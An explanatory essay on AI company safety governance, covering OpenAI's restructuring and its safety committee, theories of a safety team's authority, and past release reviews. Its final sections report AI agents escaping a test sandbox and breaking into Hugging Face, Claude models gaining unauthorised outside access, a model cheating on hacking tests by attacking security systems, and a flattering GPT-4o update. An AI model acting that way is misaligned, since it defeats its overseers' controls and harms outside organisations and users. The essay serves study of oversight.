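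OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025, subject to conditions that her office then published. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records Rob Bonta's separate agreement with the nonprofit.

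Both attorneys general required the SSC to remain a committee of the Foundation. The committee oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This is clearer than OpenAI's 2024 statement, which left some doubt about whether the committee could act alone. Although the committee oversees development, neither official text expressly gives it the power to end a training run.

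The California agreement also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. An approval right would normally mean that a release waits until the committee agrees. But the agreement also says the right should be consistent with earlier practice, and OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether every major release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee stops it.

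The chair of the SSC must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on OpenAI Group's. Zico Kolter held the post when the restructuring took effect. The chair may attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings, and must receive the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. Within a year, at least one other director must also sit only on the Foundation's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and AI policy advocates, OpenAI had not named one by early September 2026, although it had until late October.

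When OpenAI Group's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule, which OpenAI wrote into the company's charter, is stricter than the usual PBC balance it replaces. Its scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and OpenAI has not explained publicly where it draws the line. If the board cut testing time because a competitor was about to launch, for example, it would be hard to call that decision purely commercial.

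Several terms are meant to keep the attorneys general informed. OpenAI must give California a copy of the SSC contract and any important amendments, and must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior members of OpenAI Group must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must also report publicly on its mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission or a material cut in its own special voting rights. California can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense.

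The California agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, so the attorney general would have to ask the court for a remedy. Delaware's published conditions have no end date either, and Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

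Only the attorney general and the Foundation are parties to the California agreement. An OpenAI researcher who thought the SSC had approved a dangerous release could complain to the attorney general but could not sue as a party. OpenAI Group is not a party either. The attorney general can pursue the Foundation, which then has to use its powers over the company. As Not For Private Gain had argued in an earlier letter, the attorneys general could have no more authority over the mission than the nonprofit board had.

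Critics disagree about how much this is worth. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Kolter later testified that the SSC had formally asked for two models to be delayed, which is some evidence against Weissman's claim. Not For Private Gain considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but pointed out that, apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards. A director who wants a launch as a member of OpenAI Group's board may find it hard to oppose the same launch as a member of the Foundation's.

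### Could a chief executive dissolve the safety body next month?

Suppose a chief executive expects the safety body to block a launch and wants to dissolve it next month. How hard this is depends on where the company has written down the body's power.

An internal policy gives a safety body the least protection. If the chief executive controls the policy, he can issue a new version the same day. If the board has to approve changes, as it does for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, he needs to persuade a majority of directors, which he could do within a month. He might face bad publicity, or a penalty under a frontier AI statute if the company breaks its published rules, but neither gives the safety body a right to continue.

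A company could instead put the safety body in its charter. Section 141(a) lets the charter transfer powers that would otherwise belong to the board. To remove the clause, the board would have to propose an amendment and shareholders would have to approve it. A listed company would probably need more than a month to call a meeting and collect the votes. In a private company, a few large investors might be able to approve the change in writing within days. A charter clause stops the chief executive from acting alone, but it may leave the decision to investors who also want the launch.

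A special class of shares can give the decision to someone else. The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, among other things. Investors can still remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months and cannot choose the replacements. Anthropic also uses a special class of shares to give the LTBT its power over the board.

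These shares would protect the SSC from OpenAI Group's investors, but not from the Foundation. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so if the shares were its only protection, the board could abolish it by resolution. The chief executive sits on that board and, to get that resolution passed, would need to persuade a majority of his fellow directors, nearly all of whom also help run the business. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares.

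The agreement with California is the only one of the four arrangements that would stop him even if every director and investor took his side. Abolishing the SSC without the attorney general's written consent would breach the agreement, and the attorney general could ask the court in San Francisco to intervene. This is the strongest protection of the four, but it depends on an attorney general who has other cases and may not want to pursue this one. A future attorney general could also agree to end the arrangement, and neither OpenAI's staff nor the public could prevent it.

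The chief executive might not need to dissolve the committee, because the agreement protects its existence and powers but not its members. The agreement names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring. The Foundation's board could replace him with a more compliant director, as long as the new chair did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The same power would let the Foundation's board remove a chair who blocked models out of incompetence or spite.

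He could also leave the committee alone and disband the staff who test the models. The California agreement does not mention the SAG or any safety team, but it requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree, so the Foundation could demand researchers for the SSC. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

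## When is a safety team's power over colleagues legitimate?

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on Monday. The Thursday before, testers report that the model has found previously unknown flaws in software that hospitals use and has written programs to exploit them. The head of safety delays the release by three weeks so that her team can find out how easily a customer could get the same help. Anyone with the test results could use them to attack a hospital, so only twelve people may see them. The three hundred engineers who worked on the launch receive a two-sentence notice about "a serious cyber risk".

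Company policy lets her hold any release for up to thirty days, and the engineers have been able to read it for a year. They have nowhere to appeal. The chief executive can overrule or dismiss her whenever he likes. One engineer built the filters that should stop the model from helping hackers. He is fairly sure they would stop this attack too, but he can't see the results to check, and he wonders why he should do as she says.

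The best-known answers come from theorists of states, law and ordinary workplaces, none of whom applied their ideas to the safety team of an AI company. Any implications for this safety head, her colleagues and her chief executive are therefore inferences, which the theorists might have disputed.

### Believing in a right to rule

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that rulers rarely rely on fear and self-interest alone to secure obedience, and also try to make people believe in their right to command. He distinguished three grounds for this belief. Traditional authority rests on long-standing custom, as with a hereditary chief. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a person who seems to have exceptional gifts, such as a prophet. Legal-rational authority rests on rules, and people obey whoever holds an office under those rules.

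The engineers might accept the delay on any of these grounds. Perhaps the safety team has signed off on every launch since the company had ten employees, and nobody can imagine a launch without it. Perhaps the head of safety once predicted a serious failure that everyone else had dismissed, and colleagues have trusted her ever since. Or they may accept it simply because company policy gives her this power. The difference matters when she leaves. Her successor won't inherit her reputation, so if the company has relied on colleagues' reverence for her, they may ignore the next head of safety.

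Weber's types explain only perceived legitimacy. The engineers could believe the safety head has the right to delay the launch even if she had invented the thirty-day rule herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), theorists outside political philosophy often call a government legitimate if people generally accept it, but most political philosophers call this de facto authority.

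The encyclopedia also distinguishes three things that a right to command could include. A ruler may be justified in giving orders and enforcing them, even if nobody has a duty to obey. A ruler may have the power to create duties by giving orders. A full right to rule includes both, and the ruled also owe it to the ruler to do their duty. If the release system needed the safety head's electronic key, she could stop the launch alone by withholding it, and being justified in doing so might be enough. But determined engineers can usually find a way round a safety hold, for example by calling the release a "preview". She therefore needs them to have a duty to respect her decision, and a theory of her authority has to explain where that duty comes from.

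### What an employee agrees to

A safety team's power over an engineer may be legitimate because he agreed to it when he took the job. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that nobody is naturally under anyone else's command, so authority over an adult needs that adult's consent. Consenting to authority is like making a promise, but it also gives someone else the power to create new duties for you later.

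The economist Ronald Coase wrote that a worker "agrees to obey the directions of an entrepreneur", and that the contract should state only the limits of the entrepreneur's power. Employment contracts work roughly this way. An engineer agrees to follow reasonable instructions about his work, which the contract doesn't list in advance, and the company can let a manager give them. An instruction not to ship a product on Monday is as ordinary as an instruction to ship it, so the contract covers the delay even if he joined before the company had a safety team.

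The safety head's authority does not cover everything she might ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a workplace manager whose authority extends only to employees' duties at work. An employee may not refuse a task she assigns because another would be more efficient, but may refuse it because it is dangerous or immoral. By the same reasoning, the safety head could not order the engineer to lie to a regulator about why the launch was late. The engineer also has no duty to agree with her about the risk.

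The same limits apply to the chief executive's power over the safety head. Her contract probably allows him to overrule her, since she works for him, but it does not allow him to make her sign a statement that the model passed a test it failed.

The weight of the engineer's consent depends on what he knew and what he could have refused. Elizabeth Anderson points out in *When the Market Was "Left"* and the lecture that followed it that most American workers take jobs without negotiating the limits of their employer's authority. In most states, a simple disclaimer in an employee handbook is enough to keep any limits it describes from binding the employer. Senior AI researchers can often negotiate their pay and projects, but few are likely to negotiate who can delay a launch.

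A company might also treat silence as consent, for example when it emails a new safety policy to all staff and no one objects. The philosopher A. John Simmons sets four conditions for tacit consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Everyone must understand that the behaviour counts as consent. It must be clear how and when to consent, consenting must not be difficult, and the consequences of dissent must not be too severe. An email that does not invite replies or mention a deadline fails the first two conditions.

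Silence also counts as consent only when the person making a proposal has the standing to make it, as the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer argued with the example of a board meeting. If the chair proposes a date for the next meeting and nobody objects, the members have consented, but their silence would not be consent if a window washer proposed the date, because he has no standing to do so. Similarly, a safety head has no standing to announce her own powers until the board or the chief executive authorises her, so her colleagues' silence before then is not consent.

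Consent explains why the engineer should follow the company's instructions, but it would do so equally well if the company had put its head of sales in charge of safety. If the chief executive overruled the delay and ordered a launch on Monday, the engineer's contract would cover that order too. Anyone defending the safety head's power in particular has to say what is good about her having it.

### When deferring helps engineers do what they should

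The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority should serve the people under it by helping them act on reasons they already have. He was replying to Robert Paul Wolff, who held that people have a duty to judge right and wrong for themselves and that they neglect it if they do something just because an authority said so. Raz's account, which he called the service conception of authority, consists of three theses:

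1. The dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs, independently of those directives, and that bear on what they should do in the circumstances the directives cover.
2. The normal justification thesis: the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to him (apart from the directives themselves) if he accepts the directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow those reasons directly.
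3. The pre-emption thesis: the fact that an authority requires an action is a reason to perform it, and this reason replaces some of the other relevant reasons instead of being added to all of them.

The engineers would have strong reasons not to help anyone attack a hospital even if the company had no safety team. If the safety head delays the model because of the attack programs, her decision rests on those reasons and so satisfies the dependence thesis. If she delays it to embarrass the head of product or to win a larger budget, her decision does not, even if the policy gives her thirty days to use as she sees fit.

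Under the normal justification thesis, the safety head's authority is legitimate if the engineers would act on those reasons better by following her than by judging the risk themselves. They probably would, because she has seen the results and most of them have not. Suppose that in a hundred borderline launches, the engineers alone would release ten dangerous models and delay no safe ones, while the safety head would release only two dangerous models but delay fifteen safe ones by three weeks each. Deferring to her would prevent eight dangerous releases but cause forty-five weeks of needless delay. That delay is well worth accepting if a dangerous release means an attack on a hospital, but not if it means a few embarrassing screenshots.

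The engineer who built the filters is a harder case, because he knows more about them than the safety head does. Under Raz's thesis, a person's authority can be limited to certain questions and certain people. She may be better placed to decide whether to release the model, while he remains the better judge of what his filters can block. If she decides without asking him, she loses some of the advantage that justified deferring to her. She could make him the thirteenth person with access, or have one of the twelve run the attack against his filters and tell him only whether they worked.

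If a safety lead is no better at judging risk than the engineers she overrules, her expertise gives them no reason to defer to her. They might still do better with a single decision-maker, since three hundred people would reach different conclusions and any one of them able to release the model could decide for everyone. But that is a reason to have one person decide, not a reason to choose her over anyone else who judges risk equally well. If she were worse at it than the engineers, they would have this reason to follow her orders only if the benefit of a single decision outweighed her mistakes.

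An engineer who cannot see the evidence also finds it hard to know whether the person who ordered the delay has good judgment. The company could help by keeping a record of her earlier delays, what she feared each time, and what later tests found. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaws, the company can show the results to all three hundred engineers, who can then decide for themselves whether she was right to worry.

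Under Raz's pre-emption thesis, the engineer must do more than give his safety colleague's opinion some weight. Suppose he thinks the risk is small, treats her disagreement as one consideration among several, and still concludes that the company should launch. He has then relied on his own judgement in the kind of case where her better evidence was supposed to help him. According to the thesis, he should leave out of his decision the risk, the competitor's launch date and the disadvantages of waiting, because she has already weighed them. He may still argue with her and tell others that she has made a mistake.

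A safety head's decision replaces a colleague's own reasons only on matters within her authority. Judging danger is her job, so her decision settles whether a release is too dangerous, which an ordinary manager's instruction would not. It doesn't settle whether the colleague should help her delete the test results afterwards.

Raz's theory gives the chief executive a narrower power over the safety head than her contract does. He may know better whether the company can survive a three-week delay, and she would do well to defer to him about that. He probably knows less than she does about software attacks. If he hasn't looked at the results but tells her the risk is acceptable, Raz's theory gives her no reason to accept his view over her own.

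Lazar's point that competence alone does not confer a right to rule also counts against Raz. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that better compliance with one's reasons is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Kenneth Himma states the complaint in the title of his article *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*.

An outside expert who understood the test results better than the safety head would still lack her connection to the engineers. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply such a connection between a government and its people. In a company, the employment contract and the published policy can supply it by giving the safety head her position. Her better judgement gives the engineers a reason to want her in that position.

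### A kind superior can still dominate

Even if the safety head is authorised, competent and fair, the engineers may dislike depending on her to stay fair. This is a serious complaint in republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party. The theory's best-known modern defender, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, uses the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The master could start tomorrow, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. In this theory, domination means being subject to another person's power that one cannot control, even if that person never uses it.

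Anderson makes the same point about an absolute monarch's favourites. They have negative freedom, because nobody interferes with them, and positive freedom, because their privileges and well-paid posts give them plenty of options. But they lack republican freedom, because the monarch can take all of this away and throw them into a dungeon on a whim.

She applies this idea to firms. Her lecture on private government begins by describing an imaginary state, which she then reveals to be the American workplace. Almost everyone in it has a superior whose orders can change without notice or appeal. The state owns all the society's productive property and can exile people who disobey. She calls a government private if it can give people orders and punish them for disobeying, and if it treats its orders and its reasons as none of their business across a wide range of cases. She adds that this is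 a matter of degree.

The three-week delay fits part of this description. The engineers know almost nothing about the reason and have nobody to appeal to. But the safety head's power is narrow. She can hold up a product, which belongs to the company anyway, and she can't search the engineers' bags or cut their pay. The engineers may lose a launch bonus or a planned holiday, and the notice may leave colleagues thinking the engineers' work was careless. These are real losses, but smaller than many Anderson describes, such as workers losing their jobs over their private lives.

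The engineers would have a stronger complaint if the safety head could stop any project, for any reason, for as long as she liked. They might then drop research she disapproved of and avoid criticising her tests, without her ever having to delay a project. A company reviewing her record could find no abuse of power and miss that everyone was being careful not to upset her.

Anderson's book based on the lectures is also titled *Private Government*. A review of the same name (Blanc, 2018) lists Anderson's remedies as freedom to leave, a rule of law that constrains employers, stronger rights for workers, and a voice in how the firm is run. In the three-week case, rules, reasons and appeals would matter most.

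The company could limit the safety head's power by setting rules before anyone knows which project she will delay. It already publishes the thirty-day limit on holds. It could also list the hazards that justify a hold, apply the same thresholds to every team, and require someone else to agree to any extension.

If the safety team cites only "a serious cyber risk", the engineers have to guess what kind of attack the testers saw, which threshold the model crossed and what would end the delay. A better explanation would include these details, none of which would help someone break into a hospital.

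The engineer needs to be able to appeal to someone who can see the secret results and change the decision. That person shouldn't be the safety head, who would be judging her own work, or an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. The delay should stay in force during the appeal, because withdrawing a released model wouldn't undo an attack already carried out with it. If the appeal takes five days, it fits within the three weeks and need not delay the launch further.

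With such an appeal in place, the safety head could no longer decide as she pleased, even though most of the engineers would not control her decision themselves and might not know the evidence.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny asked Anderson what is wrong with being subject to someone else's will if nobody abuses the power. Blanc reports that Anderson pointed to the loss of autonomy, standing and esteem. This answer is more convincing for a warehouse worker who has to ask permission to use the toilet than for a well-paid engineer whose launch is three weeks late. It is also more convincing for the safety head herself than for the engineer.

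### The chief executive's power over the safety head

The chief executive has far more power over the safety head than she has over the engineers. He can overrule her, move her staff to other work or dismiss her. Suppose he is kind, gives her every researcher she asks for and has never overruled her. She still depends on his goodwill, much as a monarch's favourite does. She might think the tests need eight weeks but ask for three, because she guesses that three is the most he will accept. He would have done nothing to shorten the tests, and might not know that she wanted longer.

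This also weakens her claim to authority over the engineers under Raz's theory. They had reason to defer to her because she had seen the evidence. If her decisions depend on how much delay the chief executive will tolerate, the engineers are in effect deferring to him, even though he hasn't read the results.

Someone must still be able to overrule her to correct her mistakes, but nobody needs the power to dismiss her merely for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

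The company could require the chief executive to give written reasons that address the head of safety's evidence before overruling her, and to let her take the dispute to the board's safety committee first. She could serve a fixed term, during which she could be dismissed only with the committee's agreement. He could still challenge a bad decision, and she would no longer have to guess what he wanted to hear. She could still be dismissed for incompetence or for using the delay to settle a grudge.

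### Is a company enough like a state?

Anderson judges companies by standards that philosophers developed for governments. Christopher McMahon had defended a version of this approach in two earlier books. According to a review of Anderson's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McMahon described government and management as two parts of one system of social authority that is essentially political. He argued that senior executives' authority over society can be legitimate only if it is a form of political authority. He thought a democratic state could still decide that the public is better off if employees have little or no control over the orders they receive, so not every company has to be a democracy.

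González-Ricoy (2021) goes further in *Little Republics*, arguing that managers' authority is similar enough to a state's to require comparable checks, including civil liberties, the rule of law and accountability to the people they manage. He calls this requirement pro tanto, meaning that weightier considerations could override it. He does not think companies should simply copy state institutions.

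States can imprison people and companies can't, but González-Ricoy argues that this difference isn't decisive, because we expect democratic control even over acts of state that involve no force, such as a public apology. The threat of losing a job can also be frightening enough to need limits. Companies must obey national laws, but so must mayors, and we still expect towns to have checks on their mayors. The engineers could vote in every national election and still have no way to question the three-week delay.

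A more popular objection is that workers can leave. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that firms have any authority. They wrote that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna, since either side can end the relationship. Anderson answers that an employee who quits has not fired the boss, who keeps his position. She adds that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. González-Ricoy compares firms with towns. People can leave a town fairly easily, but its government still needs checks because it affects them every day while they live there. Employees are similarly under a manager's authority throughout the working day, often for years.

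These replies work well for people with few other options, but less well for AI engineers, many of whom could find another well-paid job. González-Ricoy accepts that people with scarce skills can restrain their bosses by threatening to quit, but says this doesn't protect the majority who lack such skills. In an AI company, however, people with scarce skills may be much of the workforce that a safety hold affects. An engineer who finds the safety head unbearable can probably leave, which makes his complaint about a three-week delay less serious.

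The safety head may easily find another job, and her freedom to leave protects her from an impatient chief executive. It doesn't protect the authority of her office, because if she left, he could replace her with somebody more accommodating and launch right away, as he wanted.

Coase's theory of the firm suggests a different objection, that checks on managers would destroy what makes firms useful. He argued that companies exist, even though people could trade with one another, because finding prices and negotiating contracts takes time and money, and letting a manager give orders often takes less of both. A worker moves to another department, he wrote, "because he is ordered to do so".

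Anderson describes what can happen without such orders. Between the Civil War and the First World War, some New England factories let independent contractors make each part of a product on the factory's machines. The contractors hoarded information to use in negotiations, put off improvements and wore out the machinery. An AI company that made its safety team bargain for each delay might have similar trouble, because the launch team would have a reason to hide bad test results until the teams had agreed on terms. Coase's argument therefore supports giving the safety head the power to order a delay without negotiating.

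The efficiency argument does not support letting a safety head stop a launch without explanation or appeal. González-Ricoy argues that efficiency can justify open-ended authority, but not authority that is unaccountable to the people subject to it. Many checks barely reduce efficiency, and some prevent abuses that serve no economic purpose. Anderson notes that Coase's theory also fails to explain why American employers have so much power over what workers do off duty, since a worker's choice of partner has nothing to do with productivity. A company can let the safety head stop a launch in the evening and still require her to explain the decision the next morning.

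Competition may also make companies different from states. Singer's review of the book, *Private Government* (2017), points out that managers who ignore market prices take a serious risk, and calls this a vital check on them. The economist Tyler Cowen, who replied to Anderson's lectures in person, suggested in *My Tanner lecture comment on Elizabeth Anderson* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) that her phrase "communist dictators" might be deliberate exaggeration. Blanc reports that Cowen argued that employers compete for workers by offering good conditions, and that customers and other workers may benefit when bosses monitor staff. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also asked why she had ignored evidence that most employees do not feel especially oppressed.

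Anderson replied with more examples of appalling working conditions and rejected Cowen's claim that labour markets produce good conditions or compensate workers for bad ones. Her examples show that competition doesn't prevent every abuse, but they can't show how common abuse is, so Cowen was right to ask for broader evidence on that question. An AI company would probably lose many engineers to competitors if it treated them as badly as the employers in her examples treated their workers.

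Singer has also argued that if rules make employing people too expensive, companies will turn to outside contractors instead. González-Ricoy answers that governments can extend employers' duties to companies that use contractors, as some have done with delivery and taxi apps. An AI company could similarly apply its safety holds to contractors' work as well as employees' work.

Competition restrains a safety head much more than it restrains a chief executive who overrules her. If the safety head delays too many launches, customers go elsewhere and the company notices within weeks. But the company may earn more money when the chief executive releases a dangerous model, even if a hospital that was never its customer suffers an attack the model made possible. González-Ricoy notes that even many defenders of free markets accept some regulation when a business harms people who aren't party to its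 transactions. No arrangement among the company's own staff can settle whether it has any right to decide such risks on the hospital's behalf. Competition is therefore a fair reason to ease the checks that protect engineers from the safety head, but it does little to justify leaving her unprotected from the chief executive.

### How the case fares

The last two columns are inferences from applying the theories to the three-week case, in which the engineers could not appeal and the safety head had no protection.

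| Theory | What does it require? | The safety head's power over the engineers | The chief executive's power over the safety head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber's types of authority | People believe in the holder's right to command because of custom, personal devotion or rules | Probably met, since the engineers know the policy. This does not show that she has the right | Probably met, since she knows that he runs the company. This does not show that he has the right |
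| Consent | A voluntary agreement that covers the order | Met. The contract covers an instruction not to ship | Met if he overrules her. Not met if he tells her to sign a false test report |
| Raz's service conception | The order rests on reasons people already have, and they would act on those reasons better by deferring | Met if she judges cyber risk better than they do. Doubtful on what the filters can block | Doubtful on cyber risk, if he knows less than she does. Possibly met on what the company can afford |
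| Non-domination | Those under the power have some means to control it, such as rules, reasons and appeals | Partly met. The rules are public and her power is narrow, but the reasons are thin and there is no appeal | Not met. He can dismiss her at will, however kind he is |
| Analogy between firm and state | Checks comparable to those on a state, unless something weightier overrides them | Partly met. An appeal is missing, though the engineers can leave fairly easily | Not met. Neither competition nor her freedom to leave protects the office |

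## Has the power to stop a release held when using it was costly?

OpenAI has had some kind of safety review before releases since at least 2022. Most of what outsiders know about how it worked comes from former employees who talked to journalists and from Elon Musk's lawsuit to reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, in which several current and former OpenAI leaders testified under oath in 2026. Much less is public about Anthropic, so nearly all the known cases come from OpenAI.

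### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board, whose job was to review new models for major risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, later said Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. The board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. Even then, Kokotajlo said, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the new Bing more widely.

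Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft at first denied the allegations. A spokesman said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that chat tests in India began in late 2020 and used "earlier models". But after the article came out, the company looked into Kokotajlo's allegations again and confirmed them, according to an updated version of the text on The Lowdown Blog (2024).

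Microsoft decided to run the test, and nobody is known to have objected beforehand. A review would have taken some time. It isn't clear who at Microsoft approved the test. The safety board couldn't have stopped a test it hadn't heard of, but that doesn't explain why it did nothing once it knew and let the wider launch go ahead.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also tried to avoid a review, according to Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review. An expert witness told Molo that a board could not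 accept such conduct, assuming Molo could prove it, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

Murati's evidence is stronger than Molo's contention because she was describing under oath what Altman had said to her. But it comes from a lawsuit that OpenAI called an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, and it doesn't establish whether the board eventually reviewed the model. If she is right, a chief executive can avoid a veto without overruling anyone, by persuading colleagues that a particular model doesn't need a review.

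### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Indian test was one of the red flags that led to the decision, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

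The dismissal put a company worth more than $80 billion at risk. According to TIME, Microsoft, its main investor, pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. Most employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Murati had complained about Altman's management herself, but she backed his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

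Only the board could dismiss Altman, so it is clear who decided, but much less clear how far the dispute was about safety. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, describes the directors who lost as the safety-focused ones and says they did not trust Altman to share safety-relevant information candidly. But they weren't trying to stop a particular model. They also told staff very little about their reasons, so nobody knows how many employees would have rejected a properly explained decision.

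The dismissal is therefore an imperfect test of a power to stop a release. It is still relevant, because a board has little recourse except dismissal if the chief executive ignores its order to stop a launch. After November 2023, everyone at OpenAI knew that a dismissal could be reversed. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, later argued in *The Economist* that self-regulation would be unenforceable without outside oversight, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They had an obvious interest in blaming the incentives rather than their own handling of the affair, but they had also seen those incentives more closely than almost anyone.

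### Superalignment and the GPT-4o update

In 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to keep future, much more capable AI systems acting as people intend. It publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it.

Leike said he was leaving in protest. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Holmes, a reporter at The Information, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, partly because the new structure appeared to give Altman more direct power.

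Salib argues that safety researchers would leave the best place in the world to do their work only if OpenAI had given up on safety or they were deluded about the danger. But people also resign because they distrust a boss or dislike a strategy, and researchers in other teams can still do safety research. Leike's complaint about computing power is harder to dismiss, since it is specific and he was in a position to know. It is not known how much of the promised 20% his team received or who at OpenAI decided that.

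OpenAI's Superalignment team did research and had no power to veto releases, so its closure is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would respect a veto. But it shows that a company can weaken a safety team without overruling it, by giving the team less computing power than it needs.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, even though some of the expert testers who had tried it by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

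In its own account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called its choice of favourable numbers over a few people's impressions "the wrong call". The company had no test specifically for flattery. The account refers to whoever made the decision as "we".

The testers' doubts did not stop the release, even though holding back a routine update for a week would have done OpenAI almost no harm. Testers often have a vague feeling that something is wrong, though, and a company that held back a release every time would release very little. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the numbers looked good.

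### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, the AI agents being tested broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. During the pause, it tightened network controls and expanded monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It resumed smaller runs under stricter rules and held back larger ones for longer. A large reinforcement learning run restarted on 28 August, while some small experimental runs were still on hold in September.

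Nobody is known to have objected to the training before the break-in, or to the pause after it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which executive or committee ordered the pause or what it cost, though two weeks without the most advanced training is expensive for a company racing its competitors.

The break-in made the decision to pause training easier in one respect. Before it, a safety lead would have had to persuade her colleagues that an escape was possible. Afterwards they all knew that one had happened, and a second might have brought lawsuits or new laws. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop training after a serious accident, but weaker evidence that anyone there could stop it because of a warning.

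In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. (A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a fake office network, in which a model practises tasks.) Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) normally makes development decisions between Risk Reports, but it is unclear whether the RSO, the chief executive, or a research manager acting without them ordered this pause.

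OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after concluding that the model's hacking skills might reach the company's "Critical" threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had given models very hard hacking tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

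Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Altman said the extra time had gone into meeting the safety standards such a capable model required, and told customers they would "find it worth the wait", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

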